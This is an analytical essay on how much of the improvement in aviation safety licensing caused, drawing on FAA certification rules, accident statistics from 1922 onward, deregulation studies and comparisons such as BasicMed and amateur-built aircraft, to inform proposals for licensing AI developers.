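# How Much of Aviation Safety Did Licensing Cause, and What Does That Imply for AI?

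## What counts as aviation licensing and how airline safety is measured

Aviation licensing is a legal requirement to get official permission before building aircraft for sale, flying them or running an airline. It covers the certification of aircraft and airlines as well as pilots' and mechanics' licences. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants these permissions in the United States, and other countries have similar regulators.

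People who want governments to license AI developers often cite aviation as the precedent. Flying became much safer under licensing. Barnett (2007), in *Measure for Measure*, estimates that passengers' death risk on jet flights fell by more than 90 percent between the 1960s and 2000–2006. But much else changed over the same decades. Oster, Strong and Zorn (2013), in *Analyzing aviation safety*, credit changes including more reliable engines, flight simulators, devices that warn a crew of approaching terrain, better weather forecasts and the careful investigation of past accidents. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* gives regulation some of the credit, alongside safety culture, training and technology. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain licensing caused, and the answer depends partly on what counts as licensing.

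### The permissions

A type certificate approves an aircraft design. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, the FAA issues one when it finds that the aircraft is "properly designed and manufactured, performs properly" and meets the agency's minimum standards. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes the steps. The manufacturer briefs the agency on the planned aircraft, and the FAA sets the "certification basis", the rules that the design must meet. If the design has features that existing rules don't cover, the agency can write special conditions for it. The manufacturer then drafts plans for showing compliance with each rule through tests, analyses, inspections or simulations. FAA staff review the plans and the evidence the manufacturer produces, inspect prototypes, oversee flight tests, and decide whether the design complies.

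The U.S. Code lets the FAA delegate examination, testing and the issuing of certificates to qualified private persons under its supervision.

A manufacturer needs a production certificate to build copies of an approved design. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, the agency audits the applicant's organisation, factory and quality system before granting it. A manufacturer without one may build under the type certificate for up to six months, but must present every aircraft for FAA inspection.

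Each aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate. The FAA grants it to the registered owner after finding that the aircraft conforms to its type certificate and is in a safe condition. A major benefit of holding a production certificate is that the manufacturer can get airworthiness certificates for new aircraft without further proof.

Pilots and mechanics need personal licences, which US law calls airman certificates. To issue one, the FAA must find that the person is qualified for the job and physically able to do it, and it can attach conditions such as periodic re-examination. For pilots, a separate medical certificate covers physical fitness. A pilot in scheduled airline service must hold the "airline transport pilot" grade.

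An operating certificate permits a company to operate as an airline. Of all the permissions, it comes closest to licensing an organisation rather than a product or a person. The law requires the applicant to be properly equipped and able to operate safely. For large airlines, the FAA's *Introduction to Certification* sets out five phases. After the application stages, inspectors assess the airline's systems on paper, then observe them in use with a real aircraft. This ends in proving tests, which the airline must complete before the FAA issues a certificate. Smaller operators go through a similar process, and the FAA's *14 CFR Part 135 Air Carrier and Operator Certification* lists what they need, including aircraft, maintenance, managers, manuals, training and a drug and alcohol programme.

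### What licensing does not include

Several other safety measures work alongside these permissions, and their results are easily credited to licensing. The hardest to separate is the equipment mandate, which requires aircraft to carry a given safety device. US law treats such mandates as distinct from permissions. The statute's list of sections, reproduced in OpenJurist's *Title 49*, gives emergency locator transmitters their own section, apart from those on certificates. In practice, though, regulators enforce mandates through licences, because an operator that leaves out a required device risks losing its permission to fly. Whether to credit licensing for a compulsory device is a judgement call, and it can change the final estimate a good deal. Oster and colleagues write that ground proximity warning devices have all but eliminated crashes in which a working aircraft flies into terrain,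 among the aircraft that carry them.

Air traffic control keeps aircraft apart whether or not anyone checks the airline's manuals. Inspections after a certificate is issued are more closely related to licensing, because regulators use them to find out whether the holder still deserves the certificate, but a country can issue certificates and inspect very little.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency separate from the FAA, investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, determines the probable cause and issues recommendations, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025). It cannot make rules. In 2016 it asked the FAA to require all small commercial operators to have formal safety management systems, and the FAA issued that rule in 2024, according to the NTSB's *Safety and Industry Data Improvements for Part 135 Operations*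 (2024).

Confidential reporting, liability and market pressure could all exist without licensing. Confidential reporting lets staff report errors and near misses with protection from punishment. Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause. Market pressure comes from passengers, insurers and lenders who avoid unsafe airlines.

### The three US regimes

American flying falls under three sets of rules, and much of the evidence on licensing comes from comparing them. The glossary to the NTSB's *Statistical Reviews* defines them. Part 121 governs airlines flying aeroplanes with more than nine passenger seats, or cargo aeroplanes with a payload above 7,500 pounds. Part 135 governs smaller commuter and on-demand services. The nine-seat limit applies only to scheduled flights, and charter aircraft with up to 30 seats can operate under Part 135, according to the *GenAv Guidebook* (2024)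 from NATA, a trade association. General aviation covers all other civil flying, mainly private and training flights.

The regimes differ widely in their records. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) gives these figures for 1983 to 2008:

| Kind of flying | Fatal accidents | Per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Part 121, scheduled | 64 | 0.018 |
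| Part 121, nonscheduled | 25 | 0.148 |
| Part 135, scheduled | 78 | 0.222 |
| Part 135, nonscheduled | 575 | 0.737 |
| Part 91 (most general aviation) | 10,250 | 1.520 |

The rate in the table's bottom row is about 84 times the rate in the top row. (General aviation's rate has since fallen to an estimated 0.68 for fiscal year 2024, according to the FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025).) There are at least two problems with reading the table as evidence that more licensing produces fewer deaths. First, private pilots also need licences, and their aircraft generally need airworthiness certificates, so the table compares heavier licensing with lighter licensing and has no unlicensed group. Second, nonscheduled airline flights had eight times the fatal accident rate of scheduled ones even though both fall under Part 121, so something other than the choice of rulebook must account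 for large differences.

### Measuring safety

The rates in that table are fatal accident rates, meaning the number of accidents with at least one death divided by hours flown or by flights. The measure is simple but crude. In Barnett's example, one crash kills hundreds of people in one year and two accidents kill one passenger each in the next, so risk doubles by this measure even though far fewer people die.

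Death risk per boarding divides passenger deaths by the number of times passengers boarded a flight, which answers the traveller's question more directly. Barnett himself prefers a close relative, death risk per flight. It is the chance that a passenger who picks a flight at random will not survive it:

Q = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ) / N

Here N is the number of flights, k is the number of fatal accidents, and each x is the share of passengers killed in one of those accidents. A crash with no survivors adds 1 to the sum whether the aircraft was full or half empty, and a crash that kills 15 of 250 passengers adds 0.06.

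None of these measures includes distance flown, and Barnett argues that none should, because danger is concentrated around take-off and landing. Of 15 scheduled US domestic jet flights that ended in fatal accidents between 1987 and 2006, only one was cruising when the emergency began. Oster and colleagues show the same pattern worldwide, using Boeing's figures for 2002 to 2011. Cruise takes up 57 percent of a typical flight but accounts for 11 percent of fatal accidents, while final approach and landing take up 4 percent and account for 36 percent.

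If a longer flight is hardly riskier than a short one, deaths per mile will fall whenever trips get longer, even if each flight is as dangerous as before. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9* has the data needed to calculate how large this effect can be. The calculation below uses all accidents rather than deaths, because deaths vary too much from year to year to compare single years (US airlines had 1 in 1980, 526 in 1985 and 2 in 2010).

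| US airlines under Part 121 | 1980 | 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 19 | 28 | +47% |
| Average miles per departure | 534 | 788 | +48% |
| Accidents per 100 million miles | 0.650 | 0.371 | −43% |
| Accidents per 100,000 departures | 0.347 | 0.293 | −16% |

The accident rate per mile fell by 43 percent, while the rate per flight fell by 16 percent. Longer trips alone would have cut the per-mile rate by 32 percent. This example is not a reliable guide to how safety changed over those thirty years, partly because commuter aircraft with ten or more seats moved into Part 121 in 1997, which made the series inconsistent. But crediting licensing with a fall in deaths per mile means crediting it partly with the effect of longer routes. Flight length also distorts the comparison of regimes above, which uses hours. Part 135 flights are typically much shorter than airline flights, so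 a count per flight would probably narrow the gap.

Total accidents can also be a poor guide to the risk of dying. Barnett found that, for US airlines from 1987 to 2006, years with more accidents per departure tended, if anything, to have a lower death risk per flight (a correlation of −0.18).

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Eight were fatal, about one for every 4.8 million flights, and killed 394 people on board. Another 35 people died on the ground or in other aircraft, according to IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026). The crashes of an Air India flight and a PSA Airlines flight accounted for over three quarters of the deaths on board. IATA's "fatality risk", which works like Barnett's measure, was 0.17 per million flights, compared with a five-year average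 of 0.12. Because fatal accidents are so rare, one year's figure is weak evidence about the trend.

The accident rate also depends on which organization calculates it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, reported 2.2 accidents per million departures for the same year, according to *Commercial Aviation Grew Safer Despite Higher Fatalities in 2025* (Goytia, 2026). ICAO's definition of an accident includes serious injuries, and turbulence causes many of these. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) reports an average of 22.6 turbulence accidents a year from 2020 to 2024. IATA also updates its own figures. Its *Safety Report* (2025) gave 46 accidents and a rate of 1.13 for 2024, but a year later, after revising its criteria and flight data, IATA raised those figures to 54 and 1.42.

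IATA's definition includes only flights under an operating certificate. Because every flight counted is licensed, the figures measure the safety of licensed airlines and cannot show how much licensing contributed to it.

### Working out what licensing caused

Whether licensing caused part of the safety gain depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe directly. For example, under the commuter rule that took effect in 1997, the FAA moved scheduled operators of aircraft with 10 to 30 seats from Part 135 to the stricter Part 121, and fatal accidents in scheduled Part 135 service dropped sharply. But Oster and colleagues found that fatal accidents also fell on nonscheduled Part 135 flights, which the rule did not cover, from 8.0 a year in 1990–1997 to 4.4 a year in 1998–2005. Some of the improvement in scheduled service would probably have happened without the rule.

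That comparison is a rough natural experiment, meaning a rule change or rule boundary that lets researchers compare similar groups under different rules. If the groups differ in other ways, the comparison also picks up a selection effect, which is a difference caused by who is in each group rather than by the rules. Part 135 operators have higher accident rates than airlines and lighter rules, but they also fly air ambulances at night and in bad weather, and serve Alaskan villages that lack weather reporting. The NTSB acknowledges that some of this work may be inherently riskier. Their pilots may also be less experienced, since many start their careers in Part 135 and later move to the airlines. Oster and colleagues could not test that explanation because data on the experience of pilots who did not crash are not readily available.

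Arguments about licensing also tend to conflate the effects of introducing it, making its requirements stricter, and enforcing them well. The 1997 rule is relevant to the effect of stricter requirements. Comparing two countries with the same written rules but very different inspectorates would provide evidence about enforcement. A large benefit from one of these changes does not imply a large benefit from another. For instance, the basic requirement could have removed the worst operators early on, leaving little for stricter requirements to improve later.

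The effect of introducing licensing is the most relevant of the three to AI, because most AI licensing proposals would create a new permission. Modern aviation data are least useful for measuring this effect, because they don't include airlines without a certificate.

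## What the century-long accident record shows

Nobody in the United States needed a federal licence to fly until 1927, more than two decades after the Wright brothers' first flight. The records from those years are sparse, but they are the only American figures on commercial flying without licences.

### Flying before licences

The most useful figures are for 1922, when the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, a trade body, counted about 1,200 civilian aircraft in the country. Established companies operated half of them. The rest belonged largely to itinerant "gypsy" pilots, who flew from town to town selling rides. TIME magazine reported the Chamber's results:

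| 1922 | Established companies | Gypsy pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | about 600 | about 600 |
| Accidents | 12 | 122 |
| People injured | 7 | 100 |

The gypsies had about ten times as many accidents per aircraft as the companies. The companies had good airfields, repair shops, an inspection system and experienced pilots, though no law required any of these. So a large part of the industry took considerable care without licences.

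It is harder to tell how much of the gap that care explains. The gypsy pilots were mostly young and inexperienced, bought obsolete government aircraft for a few hundred dollars, landed wherever they could find customers, and performed stunts. Some of their accidents came from the kind of flying they did, and a company pilot doing the same work might have crashed often too. The Chamber also didn't report hours flown. If each gypsy aircraft flew twice as much as a company one, the gap per hour flown was fivefold. The Chamber was also using the figures to argue for a federal law, which gave it a motive to make the gypsy pilots look bad.

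Taken at face value, the figures imply that licensing at the time could have prevented at most 110 of the 134 accidents, or 82 percent, by bringing the gypsies down to the companies' accident rate. The true figure would have been lower, because a licence cannot turn a novice with an old aircraft into an established company. Some of the gypsies might also have gone out of business anyway. According to General Aviation News (2010), the Chamber's count of operators had dropped to 60 by 1924, as the novelty of flying wore off and customers stopped paying high prices.

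The Post Office's airmail service shows that a well-resourced organisation was not enough to make flying safe. McMillan Houston Johnson writes in *Taking Off* (2011), a history of interwar aviation policy, that only eight of the first forty pilots the service hired were alive eight years later. In 1920, one in six airmail pilots died on the job. Licensing pilots would not have given them instruments or marked routes. Pilots of the period often navigated by road maps and railway tracks, and few had instruments for flying in cloud.

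### What the 1926 Act changed

The Air Commerce Act of 1926 introduced federal licensing of pilots and certification of aircraft. It also required the Secretary of Commerce to set up airways, run navigation aids, arrange research to improve them, and investigate accidents. The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr.*, a profile of the first official in charge, shows how closely licensing and certification overlapped with this other work. His Aeronautics Branch lit its first airway beacon and made its first aircraft inspection on the same day, 7 December 1926.

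The licensing rules followed on 31 December. They covered aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce and the pilots and mechanics of those aircraft. Anyone who applied on time could continue as before until July 1927. By January 1929 the Branch had finished lighting the airway across the continent. By June, seven radio beacons marked continuous courses from Omaha to New York and from Key West to Havana.

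Approval of aircraft designs was slower. The FAA's *The First Federal Aviation Regulator* counts 9 type certificates by June 1927, 47 a year later, 170 by June 1929 and 287 by January 1930. American aircraft did not all become licensed at once, so even a large effect of licensing would have appeared gradually, at the same time as the effect of the beacons. Accident investigation may have contributed less at first, because the Branch kept its findings secret. According to Randy Johnson's *The "Rock"* (2000), the press and politicians began to push for publication in late 1928.

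The industry had asked for the law. In 1921 more than fifty aviation executives petitioned the President for federal leadership. According to McMillan Johnson, Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, wrote to a congressman that aviation was the only industry asking Washington to regulate it. An editorial in Aviation Week (1923) reported that every organisation directly concerned with flying wanted federal regulation. Johnson gives several reasons for this support. Manufacturers hoped that certificates would remove unsafe designs and win public trust, airlines feared inconsistent state laws, and both wanted a national network of airways. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the government's research body, had blamed commercial aviation's slow progress on the lack of airways, landing fields and licensing, without separating their effects.

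This history makes the effect of licensing harder to estimate. Companies that lobbied for standards probably met most of them already, so any direct gain would have come from other operators. But if licences won public trust, they could have improved safety indirectly by bringing in customers and investors who paid for better aircraft. That gain would appear in accident statistics as an effect of better aircraft rather than of licensing.

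### Licensed and unlicensed flying

Unlicensed flying continued after 1927, which ought to allow a direct comparison. The Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce of America's *Aircraft Year Book* (1929) sorts the 1,062 civil accidents of 1928 by licence status:

| Status | Aircraft | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed | 503 | 556 |
| Temporary number or letter of authority | 369 | 157 |
| Unlicensed | 190 | 349 |

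Unlicensed pilots had 33 percent of the accidents, but the Chamber gives no figure for their share of the flying. Their accident rate would have been more than four times everyone else's if they did a tenth of the flying, and about half everyone else's if they did half of it. Accident rates by licence status do not appear to be available for any year in the late 1920s. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Aircraft accidents* (1931), which it sent to the Senate, covers May 1926 to May 1930 and might supply the accident counts for each group, but calculating rates would also require knowing how much each group flew.

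The 1928 total can't usefully be compared with 1922 either, because officials were by then recording all mishaps, even ones as minor as a broken wheel. Of the 1,062 accidents, 755 injured nobody.

The accident record contains one hint that licensing helped. The Chamber's figures for 1928 imply one passenger death for every 102,000 miles flown outside scheduled service. *Aeroplane Accidents in U.S.A.* (1931) gives the government's figure for the second half of 1930 as one per 543,294 miles. Licensing was spreading in those two years, and it had the most to correct in this part of aviation. However, recorded mileage outside scheduled service was 56.5 million in the second half of 1930, against 20.5 million in the whole of 1928, and more than half of the 1928 figure was the Chamber's own estimate of private flying. It seems unlikely that flying grew so fast during a slump, so some of the improvement,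 perhaps most of it, probably came from better counting of miles.

Scheduled flights were much safer than other flights under the same Act. TIME calculated from official figures for the second half of 1929 that someone flying 10,000 miles a year could expect to die in the 106th year of flying on scheduled flights, and in the 37th on other flights. The other flights included any remaining unlicensed flying, so licence status may explain part of this gap too.

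Even scheduled flying was extremely dangerous by later standards. In 1928, scheduled flights carried 52,934 passengers, of whom 13 were killed, or about one in 4,100. The Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce of America attributed most deaths on these routes to inadequate navigation equipment in the aircraft and on the ground, which forced pilots to land in bad weather. It also warned that a pilot could pass the licence examination and still lack the judgement to handle an emergency.

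### The 1930s and the 1938 Act

By the early 1930s US airlines had improved on the best earlier figures. British and Dutch airlines in the mid-1920s averaged 2.66 million passenger miles per passenger death, according to TIME. The magazine's later series for US airlines, which TIME published after the end of 1939, starts at more than eight times that level:

| Year | Passenger miles per passenger death |
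|---|---|
| 1933 | 22 million |
| 1934 | 11 million |
| 1935 | 21 million |
| 1936 | 10 million |
| 1937 | 12 million |
| 1938 | 22 million |
| 1939 | 82 million |

Safety did not clearly improve from 1933 to 1938, although the 1926 licensing law was in force throughout. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 then created an independent agency with power over licences, crash investigation, navigation aids, air traffic control, routes and fares. The next year was by far the safest in the series.

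The Act should not get credit for much of that jump. Nine passengers died in 1939, in two crashes before the end of March. The second crash killed seven, and one more of that size would have cut the figure to about 46 million. The previous years had been bad, and Congress is more likely to act after bad years, so some recovery was likely whatever the law contained. Annual deaths can rise even when accident rates fall. In 1934 airlines flew nearly 700,000 miles per accident, up from about 500,000 in 1933, but passenger deaths rose from 8 to 21, according to TIME.

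Much else in aviation was changing between the wars. McMillan Johnson describes the spread of metal aircraft, instrument flying, wing de-icing and air traffic control, and credits New Deal public works with almost 500 new airports.

### From the 1958 Act to deregulation

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 put safety regulation and air traffic control under one new agency, today's FAA. Jet airliners entered American service in the same year. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, calculated how fast the record of the large airlines changed in each decade. His figures are average annual changes, shown here beside the main laws:

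| Decade | Law | Passenger deaths per passenger mile | Accidents per departure | Fatal accidents per departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 1958 Act | −3.7% | −0.4% | −2.2% |
| 1960s | | −14.1% | −5.6% | −3.9% |
| 1970s | 1978 deregulation | −7.4% | −8.2% | −7.9% |
| 1980s | | −16.4% | −2.1% | +0.6% |
| 1990s (to 1996) | | +32.8% | +0.8% | −13.4% |

Five crashes between 1994 and 1996 killed everyone or almost everyone aboard, which distorts the last two figures for deaths. Savage puts the combined change for the 1980s and 1990s at −4.3 percent a year. Deaths per mile also fell partly because the average journey grew from just over 500 miles in 1950 to almost 1,000 in the 1990s and because crashes became easier to survive. The average accident killed 80 percent of the passengers aboard in the 1950s and less than 40 percent by the time Savage wrote.

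Savage credits the safety gains of the 1960s to jets and improvements in air traffic control. His main evidence is timing, which could also support crediting the 1958 Act. The table doesn't fit his account perfectly either, because accidents per departure fell faster in the 1970s than in the 1960s. But his explanation also covers what happened next. Accidents per mile flown fell by 92 percent between 1960 and 1980, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. After 1980 accidents per departure stopped falling, even though licensing was fully in force throughout. Savage argues that they stopped falling because safety technology stood still. In 1996 airlines were still flying the same Boeing 727s and DC-9s, and controllers were using the same technology as sixteen years earlier.

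The plateau was in accidents of all kinds combined. Fatal accidents per departure were already falling in the 1990s by Savage's figures, and they kept falling after his data end. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics reports 27 fatal accidents in 56.8 million departures from 1990 to 1996, and 13 in 74.3 million from 2004 to 2010. The rate fell 63 percent between those periods, even though the 1997 commuter rule had added smaller aircraft to the category.

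Deregulation in 1978 is a different kind of legal change. It phased out government control over fares and routes and left safety licensing in place. Critics feared that competition would push airlines to skimp on maintenance, so economists looked for a break in the accident trend. Savage describes two such studies, by Rose and by Kanafani and Keeler, both from 1990. In simplified form, they fitted this equation:

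ln(rate) = a + b × year + c × (years since 1978)

Here b is the long-run trend, and the last term is zero before 1978. If deregulation had slowed the improvement, c would be positive. Neither study found that deregulation had changed the trend, and Savage got the same result when he repeated both with data up to 1996.

He then fitted a trend to 1960–1978 only and extended it forward, which partly changed the answer. Deaths per passenger mile stayed on the trend until the crashes of the mid-1990s, but accidents per departure ended well above it. The starting year probably explains some of the disagreement. A trend that begins in the 1950s includes years when the accident rate hardly fell, so it predicts slower progress later. Savage doubts that deregulation caused the plateau, because he thinks airlines would have kept the same successful jets anyway.

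He nevertheless estimates that deregulation led to between 9 and 12 extra aviation deaths a year. About 110 passengers a year were dying in crashes when he wrote, so the trend regressions did not detect an effect of roughly ten percent. They could also fail to detect a benefit of that size from a licensing law.

### The world since 1968

The longest consistent world series uses death risk per boarding. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra updated it in 2024, and MIT News' *Study* reports their results:

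| Period | Boardings per passenger death | Improvement on previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

Flying became about 39 times safer over the whole record, as the risk fell by about 7 percent a year, or by half every decade. The last period covers only five years, so its smaller improvement does not mean progress slowed. The series includes deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

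Barnett and Reig Torra aimed mainly to measure the trend rather than explain it. Barnett suggests several causes, including collision avoidance systems, extensive training, and the work of the FAA and the NTSB. The series begins four decades after the first American licences, so it can't show what introducing them achieved. The 1928 figure of one death per 4,100 American passengers gives a rough idea of the earlier period. It implies that the death rate fell 86-fold by 1968–1977, halving about every seven years. But this compares one bad year in one country with a world average, and both licensing and nearly all of modern aviation technology arrived during the period.

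### Why the trend can't settle the question

No break in the record can be clearly attributed to any of the four laws, but licensing may still have had an effect. Suppose other causes were halving the risk every decade, and a new licensing law cut the remaining risk by 20 percent over ten years. Risk would then fall by 8.8 percent a year instead of 6.7 percent. That would be a substantial benefit, but nobody could reliably detect it in death figures that swing so much from year to year.

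The steady decline is equally weak evidence in favour of licensing. Technology could have produced the same decline if airlines had bought it for their own reasons, just as the established companies of 1922 paid for inspections. But the record might have been worse without licences. Passenger miles grew almost 35-fold between the early 1950s and the mid-1990s, while annual deaths stayed about the same. Licensing may have stopped careless newcomers from pushing deaths up as the industry grew, in which case its main effect would be accidents that never happened. It is also possible that the newcomers would have been careful without licensing.

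The record counts against the stronger claim that licensing is enough to make flying steadily safer. Licensing was in force from 1933 to 1938, when passenger miles per death showed no clear improvement, and from 1980 to 1996, when accidents per departure hardly changed.

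## What happened where licence requirements changed or differed

Comparing groups that flew in the same years under different rules is fairer than relying on long-run trends. Most examples come from private flying in the United States, where some pilots and aircraft face lighter requirements than others. Two more come from airlines, where the rules became stricter. All these cases concern changes to licence requirements rather than the introduction of licensing.

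### Medical certificates for private pilots

Until 2017, most American private pilots needed a third-class medical certificate from the FAA, which lasts five years for pilots under 40 and two years for older ones. Congress ordered a lighter alternative, BasicMed, which took effect on 1 May 2017. BasicMed pilots see an ordinary physician and take an online course, and the FAA no longer follows their health. They must have held an FAA medical certificate since 2006, and they may fly only small aircraft and not for pay.

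Mills and Greenhaw (2021), in *Estimated Accident Risk for BasicMed vs. Medically Certified U.S. Pilots*, compared 28,904 BasicMed pilots with 95,305 pilots who held third-class certificates. Both authors worked at the FAA's own medical institute. They counted accidents up to the end of 2019:

| | BasicMed | Third-class |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 190 | 486 |
| Fatal accidents | 41 | 95 |
| Accidents per 100,000 hours | 7.3 | 7.0 |
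| Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Median age | 67 | 57 |
| Had needed a medical waiver | 27.8% | 10.5% |

The main confounder is that the pilots who chose BasicMed were ten years older and far more likely to have a condition that needed a waiver. After adjusting for age, sex, waivers, experience and hours flown, Mills and Greenhaw estimated that the odds of an accident were 9 percent higher under BasicMed, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 9 percent lower to 30 percent higher. They estimated that the odds of a fatal accident were 5 percent higher, with an interval from 28 percent lower to 55 percent higher.

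These intervals leave room for a real effect. A standard approximation gives the smallest increase that a comparison of this size would reliably detect:

smallest detectable ratio ≈ exp(2.8 × √(1/a + 1/b))

Here a and b are the numbers of accidents in the two groups, and the factor 2.8 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The ratio is 1.27 with 190 and 486 accidents, and 1.69 with 41 and 95 fatal accidents. So the study could reliably detect only a rise of at least 27 percent in all accidents, or at least 69 percent in fatal ones. It would more likely than not have missed a rise of 15 percent in all accidents, or 40 percent in fatal ones.

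The FAA reported to Congress that it had found no difference in accident risk between the two groups from 2017 to 2019, according to AVweb's *FAA Report Says BasicMed Hasn’t Raised Accident Risk*. Mills and Greenhaw had warned against that inference, and the FAA's report covers the same years, so it adds little to their evidence.

A better reason to think the effect on accidents was small is that illness causes very few of them. *Determining if there is a medical vs. human factors/experience risk tradeoff* (Greenhaw and Tvaryanas, 2023) sorted mishaps from 2017 to 2019 by cause. Third-class pilots had 15 medically caused mishaps in an estimated 40.9 million flight hours, compared with 2,128 caused by human factors such as poor decisions. BasicMed pilots had 2 in 6.9 million hours, compared with 212. If dropping the FAA examination tripled the number of medical mishaps, the total would rise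 by less than 1.5 percent. Investigators surely miss some medical causes, but they would have to miss most of them for this conclusion to change much.

*Assessing Mortality Between the BasicMed Population and Third-Class Medically Certificated Pilots* (Norris, Skaggs and Chidester, 2022) matched pilots to national death records. After adjusting for age and waivers, it found that BasicMed pilots were three times as likely as pilots with third-class medical certificates to die of a stroke or heart attack, the conditions most likely to disable someone suddenly at the controls. The estimate is imprecise (39 deaths against 5, with an interval from 1.2 to 7.8), and the paper warns against reading it as a higher accident risk. It suggests that some BasicMed pilots had earlier stopped flying because they expected the FAA to turn them down.

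Autopsy evidence supports the same conclusion. Ricaurte, Mills and colleagues (2016), in *Aeromedical hazard comparison of FAA medically certified third-class and medically uncertified pilots*, examined the records of 467 pilots who died in crashes. Their indirect measure of medical risk was positive for 59 percent of the pilots who had not needed a medical certificate, compared with 25 percent of those who had.

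The FAA's medical examination therefore probably keeps less healthy pilots on the ground, as intended, but it seems to prevent few accidents because there are few it could prevent. The evidence is early, however. Half of the BasicMed accidents happened within 2.9 years of the pilot's last FAA examination, and the effect of missing those examinations could grow as BasicMed pilots age.

### Sport pilots and light-sport aircraft

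Sport pilots face looser requirements for almost every permission. Since 2004 they have been able to fly small "light-sport" aircraft with a driving licence in place of a medical certificate. They need 20 hours of flight time to qualify, half the minimum for a private pilot. Their aircraft can meet an industry standard instead of holding a type certificate.

Mills and Greenhaw cite a 2016 study that found 29.8 accidents per 100,000 hours in light-sport aircraft, against 12.7 in general aviation aircraft. The study did not adjust for differences between the pilots.

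Norris and Skaggs (2023), in *Exploring the Safety of Sport Pilots*, compared more closely matched groups. They paired each of 2,585 people who qualified as sport pilots between 2012 and 2021 with a private pilot who qualified in the same month and held a third-class medical certificate. By the start of 2023, the sport pilots had had 113 accidents and the private pilots 40. The sport pilots were 11 years older on average, and adjusting for age reduced their risk from 2.9 times that of the private pilots to 1.8 times, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.7. The gap in fatal accidents was smaller, at 21 against 11 before adjusting for age.

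Missing medical certificates explain almost none of this. Investigators listed a medical factor in seven of the 153 accidents, five of them among sport pilots. Excluding those seven leaves 108 accidents against 38, almost the same ratio. Sport pilots who had once held a medical certificate also had nearly as many accidents per head as those who never had (3.8 and 4.5 percent).

The remaining possible explanations are the shorter training, the lighter aircraft and the amount of flying. The study's main weakness is that Norris and Skaggs had no data on flight hours. If the sport pilots flew 1.8 times as much as the private pilots, that alone would explain the gap. They may well have flown more, because private pilots whose medical certificates lapsed stayed in the comparison group even though they had to stop flying or switch to another scheme. The aircraft probably matter too. The age-adjusted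 gap was widest for accidents with an aircraft-related cause, at 2.8 times, although the intervals for the different causes overlap.

At most, this case suggests that a package of lighter requirements is associated with somewhat more accidents. It can't show which part of the package is responsible, or whether the true ratio is nearer 1 or 2.

### Aircraft without a type certificate

Some people build their own aircraft, usually from a commercial kit. American law does not require a type certificate for these aircraft if amateurs do more than half the work. The NTSB's *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012) describes how little official checking remains. An inspector reviews the builder's records, looks over the finished aircraft once and issues an experimental airworthiness certificate. The FAA does not assess whether kits are airworthy, and nobody has to inspect the work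 in progress. Builders test-fly their own aircraft, typically for 25 to 40 hours, and certify in the logbook that the testing is complete.

The NTSB compared these aircraft with factory-built ones of similar kinds on personal and business flights. The figures for 2010 are:

| Per 100,000 flight hours | Amateur-built | Factory-built | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 21.17 | 9.49 | 2.2 |
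| Fatal accidents | 5.27 | 1.56 | 3.4 |

The gap may be wider than this, because the NTSB's method probably overstates the rate for factory-built aircraft. Australia has a similar record. *Amateur-built aircraft Part 2*, from the country's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, found that amateur-built aircraft had three times the accident rate of comparable factory-built ones between 1988 and 2010, and more than five times the rate of accidents with deaths or serious injuries.

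At least three things could produce such a gap: the lack of design approval, the builder's workmanship, and pilots who don't know the aircraft. The causes of the accidents help to separate them. The table below applies the NTSB's breakdown of fatal accidents for 2001–2010 to the 2010 rates, so it is only approximate:

| Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | Amateur-built | Factory-built | Share of the gap |
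|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control in flight | 2.31 | 0.46 | 50% |
| Engine failure | 0.80 | 0.13 | 18% |
| Other equipment failure | 0.47 | 0.06 | 11% |
| Everything else | 1.69 | 0.91 | 21% |

Missing approvals should affect equipment failures most directly. These failures killed people nearly seven times as often in amateur-built aircraft as in approved aircraft, but they account for only 29 percent of the gap between the two.

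A newer study, *Static Rate of Failed Equipment-Related Fatal Accidents in General Aviation* (2025), supports this part of the calculation. Among the American fatal accidents it covers, from 1989 to 2023, equipment failure caused twice as large a share in amateur-built aircraft as in aircraft with a type certificate. The NTSB's figures imply the same ratio, but the two analyses are not independent because they use the same accident database and cover some of the same years.

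The two studies disagree about which parts fail. The NTSB found that structural failures were uncommon, while the newer study found that the airframe was the most frequent equipment failure in fatal amateur-built accidents, at 36 percent. The newer study used broader categories and had few such accidents to work with. Most of these airframe failures came from errors by the builder or the kit manufacturer. Checking the design would not catch a badly assembled wing. In factory-built aircraft, the production certificate and its quality system are meant to catch assembly errors.

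Loss of control accounts for half of the gap, and pilots' unfamiliarity with their aircraft seems important in these accidents. Pilots of amateur-built aircraft had at least as much total flying experience as other private pilots, but those who crashed had much less experience in the type they were flying. In 2011, 14 of the 224 accidents happened on a new owner's first flight in a second-hand aircraft. The ATSB found the same combination of experienced pilots and unfamiliar aircraft in Australia. Design could still explain some of these accidents, since aircraft that handle awkwardly are easier to lose control of, and certification includes tests for awkward handling.

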